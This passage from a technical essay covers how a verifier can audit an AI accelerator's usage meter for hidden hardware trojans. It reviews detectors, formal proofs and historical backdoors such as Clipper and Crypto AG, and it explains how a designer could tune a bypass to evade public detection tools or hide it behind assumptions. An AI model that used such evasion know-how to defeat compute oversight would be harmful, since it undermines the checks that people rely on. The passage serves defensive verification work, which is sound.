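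UCI's results depend on the test cases. Ordinary test suites leave a lot of legitimate logic unused, so UCI raises many false alarms. Waksman (2014) points out in *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* that a dishonest supplier could also tailor the suite to protect its own logic. Here that supplier would normally be the designer, so the verifier would have to write the tests itself.

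Waksman's own tool, FANCI, doesn't need a test suite. It calculates a control value for each input of a circuit: the fraction of cases in which changing that input, and nothing else, changes the output. Take a circuit with inputs A, B and C whose output is 1 only when all three are 1. To find the control value of A, FANCI goes through every combination of the other two inputs:

| B | C | Output if A = 0 | Output if A = 1 | Does A matter? |
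|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

A matters in one case out of four, so its control value is 0.25. Ordinary circuits often have values like this. In a multiplexer that uses two selection bits to choose one of four data inputs, each data input has a control value of 0.25 and each selection bit 0.50. But the value halves with every input added to the circuit in the table. In a circuit that responds only to one particular 64-bit pattern, each input has a control value of 1/2^63, or about one in nine billion billion.

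A full truth table doubles in size with each added input, so FANCI usually samples 32,768 random rows. It then combines the control values of all the inputs that feed a wire, for example by taking their mean or median, and flags the wire if the result is below a threshold.

Waksman tested FANCI on 18 circuits from TrustHub, a public collection of designs containing trojans. Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, calls this collection the de facto standard for such experiments. FANCI flagged at least one wire of every trojan. The false alarm rate was about 8% in the group with the smallest designs and under 1% in the others. Each run took between a few minutes and an hour.

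FANCI also raised no false alarms on 54 of the 56 modules in a trojan-free processor core. Waksman estimated that the two largest modules would take 3,000 to 10,000 hours to analyze on one laptop core, which is manageable on a cluster. In a 2013 contest at New York University, teams tried to get their own backdoors past the tool. It caught all the stealthy ones but missed some that were often active, which ordinary testing is more likely to expose.

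False alarms are a particular problem with meters. Waksman's examples of legitimate circuits that FANCI is likely to flag include the top bit of a large counter and a performance counter that records an overflow. A 96-bit operation counter has many bits that will never change during the chip's life, and the gate that stops the array when the budget runs out may rarely operate. The verifier should therefore expect many alarms in the circuits it cares about most, and will have to explain each one by hand.

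*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) presents a third method. It records which combinations of inputs the tests have exercised, lets the output take any value for the rest, and then simplifies the logic. An input that the simplified logic no longer needs made no difference in any case the tests covered, so it might be a trigger. Suppose the signal that starts the array depends on the command, the budget and a third input, and the third input was never 1 during the tests. After simplification, the start signal depends only on the command and the budget, and VeriTrust reports the third input.

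Zhang and colleagues put 33 trojans into an open-source system built around a 32-bit processor and ran its 17 test cases. VeriTrust detected all 33 and UCI detected 19, but the researchers had rewritten some of the trojans specifically to escape UCI. VeriTrust made the tests take about 35% longer.

The method assumes that the test cases are trustworthy and that the tests would reveal any trojan that became active. An honest designer would satisfy both assumptions. The method also looks only for extra behaviour alongside the normal function. Zhang and colleagues say it can't detect a trojan that replaces part of that function, but they consider the threat small because thorough testing should catch such a trojan. This is less reassuring for a meter, because no test will expose a bypass that relies on a gap in the specification.

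Researchers who knew how UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust work have since built trojans that escape all three. The designer can read the same papers and revise its own files in private until the published tools detect nothing. A clean result from a public tool is therefore weak evidence that a capable designer has not hidden a bypass, though an alarm still deserves investigation.

The verifier can reduce the designer's advantage by announcing its tools and settings only after the designer has signed the list of hashes. The designer then has to prepare for every tool and setting the verifier might use. FANCI's random sampling helps for the same reason. The verifier could also keep some tools secret, but then it would have to test them without outside help.

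### Detectors that learn from examples

Recent detectors mostly learn from labelled examples of clean and trojaned circuits. Some use graph neural networks, which treat a circuit as a network of connected parts, and others use language models, which process the RTL as text. Researchers usually score them on recall, the share of trojans they find, and precision, the share of alarms that are correct. The F1 score combines the two and has a maximum of 1.

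*TrojanLoC* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) has some of the best published results. The researchers started with about 4,000 clean designs and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write four trojaned versions of each: one that changed the design's function, one that leaked information, one that denied service and one that slowed the design down. This gave them more than 17,000 trojaned designs, with a label on every line. They deleted comments and variable names that revealed the trojans.

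TrojanLoC uses a language model fine-tuned on RTL to turn each module into a list of numbers, from which a small classifier labels the module clean or trojaned. A second classifier does the same for each line, taking the neighbouring lines into account. The tool scored an F1 of 0.99 on modules and 0.92 to 0.93 on lines, the latter averaged over clean and trojaned lines. When it ranked lines by suspicion, the real trojan lines were consistently in the top 3–5%, so a reviewer could start there.

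About 80% of the modules contained trojans, which makes the module score look better than it would in practice. The published precision and recall imply that TrojanLoC wrongly flagged roughly 4–8% of clean modules. In a design with 10,000 modules, one of which contains a bypass, the tool would probably flag that module along with 400 to 800 clean ones.

Older detectors did poorly on the same test set. GNN4TJ, a graph network that analyzes the flow of data through the RTL, was only 27% accurate and could not process 14% of the designs. Another graph network, TrojanSAINT, reached 80%, which is no better than calling every design trojaned. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, reached 94% when the researchers simply asked it whether each module contained a trojan. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so an auditor could probably do better with one today.

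In *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026) tried to identify individual trojan gates in netlists. They used decision trees and five simple measurements of each gate, such as its distance from the nearest register. They mainly wanted to give engineers reasons they could check, for example that a gate combines many inputs close to an output. Engineers can clear an alarm faster when it comes with such a reason than when it comes with only a score.

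*Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) used the test cases from a 2025 contest run by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software. Contestants knew the ten possible types of trojan in advance and had to find them in 60 new netlists, 20 of which were clean. The researchers' hand-written rules for recognising the types scored an F1 of 0.957 at picking out the trojan gates. A small language model they trained for the same job scored 0.254.

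| Detector | Test | Trojans found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanLoC (Xiao, Wang and colleagues) | 4,407 RTL modules, about 80% trojaned | 99% of trojaned modules | About 4–8% of clean modules |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | The same modules | 94% of trojaned modules | About 4% of clean modules |
| Decision trees (Whitten and colleagues) | 11,392 gates, 72 of them in trojans | 50 of the 72 gates | 54 gates |
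| Hand-written rules (Nader Tehrani and colleagues) | 60 netlists, ten known types of trojan | 96% of trojan gates | 1 of 20 clean netlists |
| Top five contest teams, on average | The same netlists | 92% of trojan gates | 30% of clean netlists |

The hand-written rules did best because the people who wrote them knew what to look for. A verifier should run rules for every known type of trojan, since they take little effort to run and a careless designer might reuse a known trojan. But these rules don't address a bypass designed for one particular meter.

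### Whether the scores carry over to a real accelerator

TrustHub often contains several trojaned versions of the same host circuit. If some versions are in the training data and others are in the test data, a detector can score well by recognising the host. Xiao, Xu and colleagues measured this effect with 16 netlists from five families of host circuit. The better of their two tree-based detectors scored an F1 of 0.946 when they mixed all the gates before splitting them, and 0.732 when they held out one netlist at a time. When they held out a whole family, its F1 was 0.464 and its recall fell from 94% to 55%.

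The last figure is the relevant one for a proprietary accelerator, because the detector will not have trained on any design from that family. The drop appeared in all five families and persisted with different random seeds and measurements. The researchers say that five families are too few to predict the size of the drop elsewhere, and they make no claim about industrial designs or attackers who adapt to the detector.

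A similar problem may affect TrojanLoC. Its dataset has four trojaned versions of each clean design, and the paper doesn't say whether versions of the same design could appear in both the training and test sets. GPT-4.1 also wrote all of the trojans, so the detector may have partly learned patterns specific to that model's code.

Graph networks also scored very well on designs similar to their training data. *Hardware Trojan Detection using Graph Neural Networks* (2022) reported 97% recall on RTL from an expanded version of TrustHub. It used the same kind of data-flow graph as GNN4TJ, which did very badly on TrojanLoC's data.

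However, Whitten and colleagues cite SALTY, a graph-based detector with much richer measurements, which found 98.5% of trojan gates even when its developers held whole families out of training. It also correctly cleared 98.1% of normal gates, but that leaves 19 false alarms per 1,000, which would mean about 190 in a 10,000-gate security block and 19 million in a billion gates of logic. The decision trees from Whitten and colleagues raised 4.74 per 1,000, which would mean about 47 in the block and 4.7 million in the billion gates. A small team could check the block's alarms, but millions would be too many for any team.

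The trial closest to a real audit is by Hallman and colleagues at OneSpin Solutions, a maker of verification software, and The Aerospace Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government on space systems. They ran a commercial scanner, which looks for known trojan patterns and unusual code, on 90 designs. The designs included several processors and had between about 100 and 100,000 flip-flops, circuits that each store one bit. In the results they published in detail, average run times ranged from under a minute to 11 hours. The scanner reported at most 15 possible triggers per design and fewer than 100 false alarms in total. It missed the trojans in ten designs.

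Aerospace's engineers, an independent team, wrote nine of the trojans themselves and put them into three realistic designs. The scanner detected one of the nine, and the other eight made up most of the misses in the whole trial. The missed trojans generally resembled ordinary code, and software can't recognise such code as wrong without information about what the design is meant to do. Hallman and colleagues conclude that such a scan can raise confidence in a design but can't show that it is free of trojans.

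None of these experiments covered a complete commercial accelerator, and in most of them the trojans were finalized before the detector ran. Even a detector's low score on unfamiliar circuits therefore probably overstates how well it would do against a designer that knows which tools to expect. The verifier needs to find only the hidden features that affect the array, the count or the signed report, so it can start with alarms in the areas it has mapped. The detectors can help it decide what to read first in those areas. If they find nothing, the verifier still has to do the reading and attempt the formal proofs, which are possible only with a clear specification.

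### What open-source roots of trust add

The audit of the root of trust may already be largely done, because some designs are public. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust that Google and several partners launched in 2019. The project is managed by lowRISC, a non-profit company in Cambridge, England, and publishes its RTL, firmware, documentation and test suites. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is a similar block designed to go inside larger data-centre chips. Its code is also public.

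An open design gives the verifier a reference that doesn't come from the designer's private files. Outside engineers can examine it for years before anyone needs it for an inspection, and competing companies have reason to look for each other's mistakes. The verifier can hash the public version, compare it with the designer's copy and concentrate on the differences. OpenTitan, one such design, also documents its life-cycle states, from factory testing to normal service, and which debugging functions each state allows. An auditor would otherwise have to compile such a list from the code.

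Some of the most sensitive parts are still private or specific to one chip. A company that puts Caliptra in an accelerator supplies its own fuses, memories and usually its own source of random numbers, and it loads the secret values that the chip derives its keys from. Auditing the public RTL therefore cannot rule out predictable or copied keys.

The connections to the rest of the chip are private too. Caliptra can sign a measurement from another part of the chip, such as a meter, but it can't check whether the measurement is true. Neither project includes a meter that counts an accelerator's operations, so the designer would add one, along with the wires connecting it to the array and the signing block. A bypass would be most useful to the designer in these added parts, which the open-source review doesn't cover.

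Publishing the meter's design, as Caliptra's founders do with their security block, would close part of the gap, but someone would still have to check how the meter is connected in each new accelerator.

### Skipjack and Crypto AG

Outside experts have reviewed a secret government design for hidden weaknesses before. In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority recover the key. The chip used Skipjack, a classified National Security Agency (NSA) cipher. To address suspicions that Skipjack had a back door, the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it.

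The five had only weeks, so they relied partly on the NSA's own evaluation and ran some tests themselves. Their interim report that July found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. This judgement has held up. After the NSA declassified the cipher in 1998, researchers found an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, but nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher.

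The report covered only the cipher and left the rest of the system for later. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a flaw in that system. Each Clipper message carried a field that let officials recover the key, and the receiving chip would not decrypt the message unless the field was valid. But the chip checked the field with only a 16-bit checksum, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass. Blaze showed that a user could find one by trial and error in about 42 minutes on average. The conversation would still have the full protection of Skipjack, but officials could not recover the key from the field.

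The experts were asked about the cipher, and it was sound. The failure was in the part that gave the government its access, which corresponds to the meter and its reports in an accelerator. An audit that certifies only the signing block would repeat this mistake. The verifier should state in its findings which circuits, protocols and firmware it examined, so that nobody assumes the approval covers more than that.

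The Swiss company Crypto AG, which sold encryption machines to more than 120 governments, is an example of a maker that weakened its own products. The CIA and West Germany's intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the company in 1970, as The Washington Post and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported in 2020. The BND gave up its ownership in the 1990s, and the CIA remained an owner until 2018. For decades, the company sold many of its customers machines with deliberately weakened encryption that the agencies could break.

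Customers had the machines the whole time, and some were suspicious. A few of the company's engineers noticed that the algorithms were weak, but managers overruled or dismissed them. According to the Post, the agencies wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like human error if found. The case is a poor precedent for relying on staff to notice and report a bypass, at least when their managers control what they may investigate.

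The case also shows the limits of searching for rarely used circuits. The weakness was in the algorithm the machines ran every day, so it needed no dormant logic, and a tool like FANCI would have had nothing unusual to flag. To find it, a customer would have needed the full algorithm and cryptographers able to analyse it independently of the company. An accelerator's verifier likewise needs cryptographers to examine how the chip generates its keys and signs its reports, as well as engineers to trace its wires.

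## Proving properties of the design formally

Formal verification can show that a meter never miscounts, because it mathematically proves that a design has a stated property in every state it can reach. Tracing the wires around the meter shows only what could affect the counter, and a search for suspicious circuits may find a fault but cannot prove that there are none. The verification software treats the chip as a state machine whose state is the contents of all its registers. On each clock cycle, the chip moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the inputs.

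### Checking a three-bit budget

Suppose the example accelerator's usage budget has only three bits, so it holds a number from 0 to 7. It follows these rules:

- The budget is 0 at power-on.
- A licence adds 4. The chip accepts one only when the budget is 3 or less, so the total always fits.
- In a working cycle, the array performs two operations and the budget falls by 2.
- The array stops when the budget is 0.

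In each cycle, the chip accepts a licence, works or does nothing. The property to prove is that the budget is never 1. If it were, the array would still perform two operations, and the budget would fall to −1, which a three-bit register stores as 7. It would then go to 5, 3, 1 and back to 7, so the array would never stop.

Model checking starts at power-on and works out every state the machine can reach, one cycle at a time:

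| Cycles since power-on | Possible budgets |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 4 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4 |
| 3 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |
| 4 | 0, 2, 4, 6 |

The last two rows are the same, so no later cycle can add a new value. The list doesn't include 1, which means the property holds however long the chip runs.

Bounded checking stops after a fixed number of cycles. It takes less computation than a full proof, and any violation it finds is real, but a pass covers only the cycles it explored. For example, the statement "the budget never exceeds 4" would pass a two-cycle check, although the budget can reach 6 in the third cycle. A trojan with a slow enough trigger can escape detection in the same way. Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues confirmed this with a commercial tool in *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018).

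Proof by induction avoids the list and the time limit. It shows that the property holds at power-on, and that no single cycle can take the machine from a state with the property to a state without it. Here the second part fails at first, because a budget of 3 has the property (it isn't 1) but falls to 1 after a working cycle. The table shows that the budget can never be 3, but induction covers every state with the property, including those the machine can't reach.

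The remedy is to prove the stronger property that the budget is always even. It is 0 at power-on, and adding 4, subtracting 2 or doing nothing keeps it even. Since 1 is odd, the original property follows. Engineers call a supporting fact like this an invariant, and finding one is often the hardest part of the job. The same short proof works for a 64-bit budget, which has about 18 billion billion possible values.

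Formal verification tools usually turn the question into a logical formula rather than listing states one by one. They pass the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist.

### The four claims as assertions

Engineers write properties for these tools as assertions, statements about signals that must always hold. In SystemVerilog, a common language for describing hardware, the four claims look like this:

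```
claim_1: assert property (@(posedge clk)
           ops > 0  |=> count == $past(count) + $past(ops));
claim_2: assert property (@(posedge clk)
           ops == 0 |=> count == $past(count));
claim_3: assert property (@(posedge clk)
           sign     |-> reading == count);
claim_4: assert property (@(posedge clk)
           mode inside {START, RUN, SAVE, TEST, DEBUG, UPDATE});
```

Here `ops` is the number of operations the array performs in a cycle, and `count` is the counter's value. `|=>` means that if the left side is true in one cycle, the right side must be true in the next. `|->` means that the right side must be true in the same cycle, and `$past` gives a signal's value one cycle earlier.

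Proving claim 4, that no mode suspends the rules, takes two steps. The first three assertions contain no exception for any mode, so the tool has to check them in all modes. The fourth assertion requires the chip to stay within the six modes in the specification.

Engineers often add a clause that turns an assertion off during reset, to avoid false alarms. *Assertain* (Tarek, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a tool that uses language models to write assertions, requires this clause in every assertion. That is reasonable for most circuits, but in a meter it would leave claim 4, which covers start-up, unchecked during reset. A designer could then hold the meter in reset while the array worked, and the assertion would not detect it.

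Now suppose the designer's RTL contains a bypass. The mode register has three bits and therefore eight possible values, of which the specification uses six. One of the spare values, 6, selects an undocumented test mode. In that mode the array runs normally, but the counter stands still. Given the first assertion, the model checker searches for a way to break it and returns a sequence of states:

| Cycle | Mode | Operations performed | Counter at start of cycle |
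|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start-up | 0 | 500 |
| 1 | Factory test | 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 6 (undocumented) | 112 | 500 |
| 3 | 6 (undocumented) | 0 | 500 |

The array performed 112 operations in cycle 2, so the counter should have read 612 in cycle 3. Anyone with the RTL can replay these steps in a simulator and see the same result. If the chip needed a secret series of commands to enter mode 6, the steps would include them, because the solver works out the inputs from the logic rather than finding them by chance.

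The designer corrects the fault by removing the mode from the counter's logic, so that the counter adds `ops` in every cycle. The first two assertions now pass by induction without any extra invariant, because the next count is the present count plus `ops` whatever state the chip is in. The fourth assertion passes once the designer also deletes mode 6.

Blocking entry to mode 6 would be a weaker fix, because the counter's exception would remain and the proof would depend on the mode register never holding a 6. Any later change that allowed the register to hold a 6 would bring the bypass back.

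### What can influence the counter

Claims 1 and 2 tie the counter to `ops`, so they ensure a correct count only if `ops` is correct. If firmware can make `ops` read low by writing to a debugging register, both claims still hold but the count is wrong. Information-flow tracking, which identifies the signals that can influence a chosen signal, closes this gap by tracing back to the operations that the chip issues to the array.

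Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing*, start from a standard definition called non-interference. A signal f depends on some permitted inputs P and may or may not depend on other inputs S. S has no influence on f if

f(P, S) = f(P, S′) for every P, S and S′.

For the meter, f is the count and P is the series of operations issued to the array. S is everything else, including firmware, debugging registers, the mode and the chip's pins. The tool makes two copies of the design with the same starting count. It issues the same operations to both and lets everything else differ. If the solver proves that the counts always match, nothing except issued operations can influence the counter. If it finds a mismatch, it shows which setting caused it.

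This proof can't replace the assertions, because a counter stuck at zero would pass it. So would a counter that ignored one special command, since the proof allows commands to influence the count. The first assertion would catch both faults, provided that `ops` was accurate.

A method that needs less computation uses one copy of the design and adds a "taint" bit to each signal, which marks the signal as possibly influenced by a source. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. If one input is tainted and the other is an untainted 0, the output is 0 whatever the tainted input does, so a precise rule leaves the output untainted. A simpler rule taints the output whenever either input is tainted. Both rules catch every real flow in the run under test, but the simpler one raises more false alarms.

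Even precise taint-tracking rules raise some false alarms. The expression (c AND d) AND (NOT c AND d) is always 0, so c can't influence it. But when d is 1, each half carries taint from c, so the rules mark the result as tainted too.

Tracking taint more precisely makes a design larger and slower to simulate. On the largest processor core that Fan and colleagues tested, which has 136,000 cells (basic units of logic), the leading method made the design 5.81 times as large and the simulation nearly 144 times slower. Their tool adds precision only where a false alarm shows it is needed. Across all the cores, it cut the average slowdown from about 35 times to 1.8 times. These slowdowns are for simulation, which covers only the runs someone chooses to test. Proving a property for all runs requires a model checker, whether or not the design includes taint bits.

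### Trojans found by formal methods

The experiment closest to a meter audit used a small neural-network accelerator that recognises handwritten digits. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues planted several trojans in the accelerator. Seven days of random simulation triggered none of them. They then used a commercial tool to check whether data could reach the arithmetic without coming from the memory, and whether the network's weights could reach the output without going through the arithmetic. The tool found every trojan, in 0.3 seconds on average. One trojan leaked the weights and left the network's accuracy at 99.64%, so checking the accelerator's answers would not have exposed it.

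A verifier could ask the same kind of question about a meter, such as whether a command can reach the array without passing the gate that the budget controls. But Chen and colleagues had written the trojans themselves and knew which paths to ask about, and their accelerator is tiny by commercial standards.

Nahiyan and colleagues adapted software that chip companies use to design factory tests. This software looks for input patterns that would reveal a wire stuck at 0 or at 1. If an output can reveal both faults, information can flow from the wire to that output. Nahiyan and colleagues used this method to list every place where a secret key could show up in several encryption circuits, most of them from TrustHub. In 12 cases with trojans, the method took between 1.5 seconds and about six minutes to identify the places where the key should not appear. It can also work backwards, listing the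 registers that can influence a protected one, which is the more useful direction for a meter.

They also describe a problem with factory test circuits. Many chips can link their registers into long chains so that testers can shift data through them. In that mode nearly everything influences everything else, so taint tracking becomes useless. Engineers can run the analysis with the chains turned off, but the result would then leave out factory test, which claim 4 covers. It would be simpler to leave the counter out of the chain and test it another way.

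Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, found a way to detect trojans with slow triggers. They too compare two copies of one design, but each copy may start in any state, including the one just after the trigger has finished. The solver therefore doesn't have to work through the trigger sequence, however long it is. The copies then receive the same inputs, and any difference in behaviour may be a trojan. The method needs no golden reference or specification.

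Duque Antón and colleagues' method found all 28 trojans in a set of encryption accelerators, and each property took one to three seconds to check on a desktop computer. Failed proofs exposed 27 of the trojans, and a structural check for signals that the proof didn't cover found the other one. The researchers also proved that the clean versions of the accelerators were free of this kind of trojan, after dismissing two false alarms.

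The method works on accelerators whose results don't depend on earlier inputs. A running counter records earlier activity, so two copies with different histories would hold different counts even if the design had no bypass. Duque Antón and colleagues let an engineer review such a difference and then assume that the register starts with the same value in both copies. For a meter, the verifier could assume that the two counts start equal and prove that they stay equal, but it would also have to review every other register that carries history.

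### How a true proof can mislead

Each of these proofs establishes a particular statement, which can be true but of little use. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) points out that a weak or misread assertion may still be provable, and that the result depends on the assumptions behind it.

The simplest failure is a missing property. Nahiyan and colleagues ran a commercial path-checking tool on two trojans that send a secret key to internal registers and leak it through the chip's power use. The tool found neither trojan because they had checked only for paths to the chip's outputs. If the example accelerator had a second array with no connection to the counter, and `ops` described only the first array, all four assertions would still hold. The proof also doesn't cover a bypass added after the RTL stage.

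Assumptions can also hide a bypass. Tools need assumptions about inputs, or they raise alarms about situations that can't happen. Engineers might reasonably assume that the test pins are off, but that assumption would make the worked example pass with mode 6 still in place. The NVDLA control module that Hasan and colleagues tested presents a similar problem. A proof that only trusted software can change a setting behind that module would have to assume that something upstream filters the requests. If two assumptions contradict each other, no state satisfies both, and the tool can "prove" anything.

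The verifier should write the proof's assumptions itself or approve each one. It also needs a separate proof that each assumption holds, or a physical reason that it does, such as a fuse that permanently disables the test pins.

An assertion is vacuous if it is true only because its condition never arises. The third assertion covers cycles in which `sign` is 1. If the signing block starts on a different wire and `sign` is always 0, the assertion passes without checking any signatures. According to *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean* (2026), Beer and colleagues at IBM reported that typically 20% of formulas in a first round of formal verification were trivially true, and that this always pointed to a real problem. The usual safeguard is to ask the tool for an example run in which the condition does arise.

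That safeguard would not catch every empty check. *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes checks that compare two values from the same faulty component. These checks aren't vacuous by the usual definitions, but the fault can alter both values and leave the comparison true. The first assertion has this weakness if the counter block supplies both `ops` and `count`. The verifier should derive `ops` separately, for instance from the signals that switch on each multiplier.

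To save time, engineers often have the tool treat a large block as a black box whose outputs can take any value. The proof then holds whatever the block outputs, but it doesn't cover what happens inside the block, which could include unmetered arithmetic. If someone stops false alarms by assuming that the block behaves well, the proof also no longer covers outputs that break that assumption.

### Behaviour that the specification leaves undefined

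An assertion can't check behaviour that the specification doesn't define. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, found a test that doesn't require deciding what the right behaviour would be. They reason that if a signal has no meaning under some condition, its value shouldn't matter under that condition.

One example is a queue with a "read" signal. When nothing is being read, the specification doesn't define what is on the queue's data wires. A circuit that works as intended ignores those wires until the next read. So if changing their value before then changes an output or a stored value elsewhere in the chip, some part of the chip is using data it should ignore.

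Let x be the signal, K the condition under which it has no meaning, and f the rest of the design. The solver looks for two values of x, called x₀ and x₁, such that

K is true and f(x₀) ≠ f(x₁).

If no such values exist, x has no effect while K holds. If they do exist, the solver returns them, and an engineer can trace the path. This property is again non-interference, but only under condition K. In the example accelerator, x could be the command wires and K the condition that the queue is empty. The values on those wires should then not affect the array, the counter or the budget.

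The test worked on two small designs, an adder with about 840 gates and a serial-port controller with about 5,830. It raised no alarms on the clean versions. When each design contained a trojan, it flagged two of the adder's four input signals and all three signals tested in the controller. Fern (2016), in *Verification Techniques for Hardware Security*, reports total run times of under a second for the adder and under nine seconds for the controller.

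A variant that used standard equivalence-checking software failed on the controller because the software examined only one cycle at a time, while the controller stores its inputs before using them.

The harder task is listing every pair of signal and condition. Fern and colleagues describe their own lists as far from complete. For standard connections between blocks, an engineer can work through the published protocol. For other circuits, Fern suggests making many small changes to the design and running the normal tests on each version. If a change causes no test to fail, it may point to behaviour that nobody specified.

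Once a verifier has filled in the 24-row table for the example accelerator, it has already covered the meter itself. Fern's test is then most useful where the meter connects to the designer's own circuits, whose specification the verifier didn't write.

### Which blocks can be proved completely

Each extra one-bit register doubles the number of possible states. A block with 300 of these registers has more states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and an accelerator has many millions of registers. Good solvers avoid checking most of these states one by one, but they can't always determine in advance which parts of the state matter.

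A tool can discard any logic that has no route to the signals in an assertion. In a well-separated meter, this leaves only the counter, the budget, the gate and the circuits that produce `ops`. The security blocks in Petrie's proposal have about 10,000 gates each, less than twice the size of Fern's serial-port controller. A complete proof of the four claims for a block of that size looks practical with today's tools, if its designers kept it simple.

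The multipliers in the array are harder to verify. Guo, Dutta and colleagues (2015), in *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation*, report that ordinary equivalence checking fails on complex arithmetic with wide numbers. Algebraic methods have taken a few hours to verify 163-bit multipliers of a type used in cryptography. The meter's claims are about how many operations the array performs and don't require the answers to be right, so the verifier can leave most of the arithmetic out of the proof after confirming that each "on" signal starts only as much work as the counter records.

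Existing performance counters are much less suitable, because the proof would have to cover every processor core that can change them and every firmware version those cores run.

A complete proof of a whole accelerator is not yet feasible. An H100 would be thousands of times larger than the largest core that Fan and colleagues tested, even if each cell in that core stood for dozens of gates. The proof would also need a complete specification of the accelerator, and Fern argues that nobody can write one for a chip with billions of transistors.

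The verifier can still search the connections of the whole chip for wires that lead to the array. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the netlist, so the search can cover billions of gates. It finds every physical route, including many that the chip can never use, and the verifier can then try to prove those routes harmless one at a time. Proving a property of one compute unit also saves work, because the proof holds for every identical copy, as long as the connections around each copy are the same.

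### Assertions written by AI

Writing assertions takes skill and time, and in 2026 several groups tried using language models to do it. In *CHARGE*, Tan and Sturton (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write security assertions for three open-source chip designs from a hardware hacking contest. The model received the RTL and, instead of a specification, a public catalogue of hardware weaknesses. Its assertions caught 27 of 42 known bugs.

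Breaking the task into steps mattered more than the choice of model. On the newest design, which has 14 known bugs, GPT-4.1 caught one bug when simply asked for assertions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught three and Gemini 2.5 Pro caught six. The CHARGE procedure divides the job into identifying what needs protection, stating how it should behave, and then writing the assertion. With that procedure, each model caught 11.

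The assertions missed bugs mostly in long files. Modules where they caught a bug averaged 355 lines, and modules where they missed one averaged 872. In three cases, the model appeared to learn the wrong rule from the RTL. One design lacked a transition between two states, and the model wrote an assertion forbidding that transition.

That last failure is especially serious when the designer is the suspect. A model that infers the rules from the designer's code may turn a bypass into a requirement, and the proof will then pass. The verifier should have the model write assertions from the approved specification and use the RTL only to look up signal names.

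People make mistakes in assertions too. Tan and Sturton found that three of the human-written assertions for these designs were wrong. One covered the wrong range of addresses, and two checked for a result in the wrong clock cycle. CHARGE's versions of all three were correct. CHARGE also exposed a bug that wasn't on the contest's list, in which a reset didn't clear an encryption key.

Newer models also write more usable assertions. Tarek and colleagues cite earlier tests in which only about 40% of assertions from standard language models were valid. Their Assertain tool, using GPT-5, produced 395 correct assertions for 11 designs, compared with 245 from GPT-5 alone. Between 88% and 100% of Assertain's assertions for each design were correct. However, their figures for correct syntax and correct function are identical for every design, so the test may not have distinguished assertions that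 run from those that state the right rule.

The best way to audit an assertion is to plant a fault and see whether the assertion fails. *AssertLLM2* (2026) includes this test in its benchmark because a set of proven assertions can cover much of a design and still check only shallow properties. *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) uses planted faults to reject assertions that are vacuous or don't distinguish faulty from correct behaviour. *Iterative LLM-Based Assertion Generation Using Syntax-Semantic Representations for Functional Coverage-Guided Verification* (2026) matches each assertion to a statement in the specification, which reveals any statements that still have no assertion.

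For a meter, the verifier could plant faults such as a counter that stops in one mode, a reading that comes from an old copy, or a route that bypasses the gate. Each fault should make at least one assertion fail, and if one doesn't, the list of properties is incomplete.

The audit itself can also go wrong. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked language models for 1,860 test plans for small hardware designs, to see how many of 124 planted security faults the plans would catch. The model provider's system accepted 1,857 of the plans as correctly formatted, but only nine passed the stricter rules of the program that was to run them. The instructions to the models had left out one of those rules, which concerned resets. Xiao and colleagues therefore treat the result as a fault in their own experiment and draw no conclusion about the models. They advise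 putting the exact file that will serve as evidence through the whole process, because a format check shows very little.

### Cheaper proofs and the choice of properties

Proofs are much easier to check than to write, so the accelerator's designer would write them and the verifier would only check them. Guo and colleagues describe such an arrangement, called proof-carrying hardware, in which the customer gives the supplier a specification and a list of security properties. The supplier delivers the RTL with proofs, and the customer checks them quickly with Coq, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The verifier would have to use its own software to translate the RTL into Coq's language, because a proof about a faulty translation would be worthless.

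In 2015, Guo and colleagues said that proving properties of large systems this way took too much effort and time. Both are falling fast. Dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Anthropic published the proof in September 2026 and described the work in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026). In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026), the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff completed it in 24 days, and the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

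Proofs about chips tend to be long and tedious rather than deep, so the same methods should suit them. A team of agents could search for invariants, try them, and discard those that fail. The agents don't have to be reliable, and either side can run them, as long as the verifier trusts the program that checks the result.

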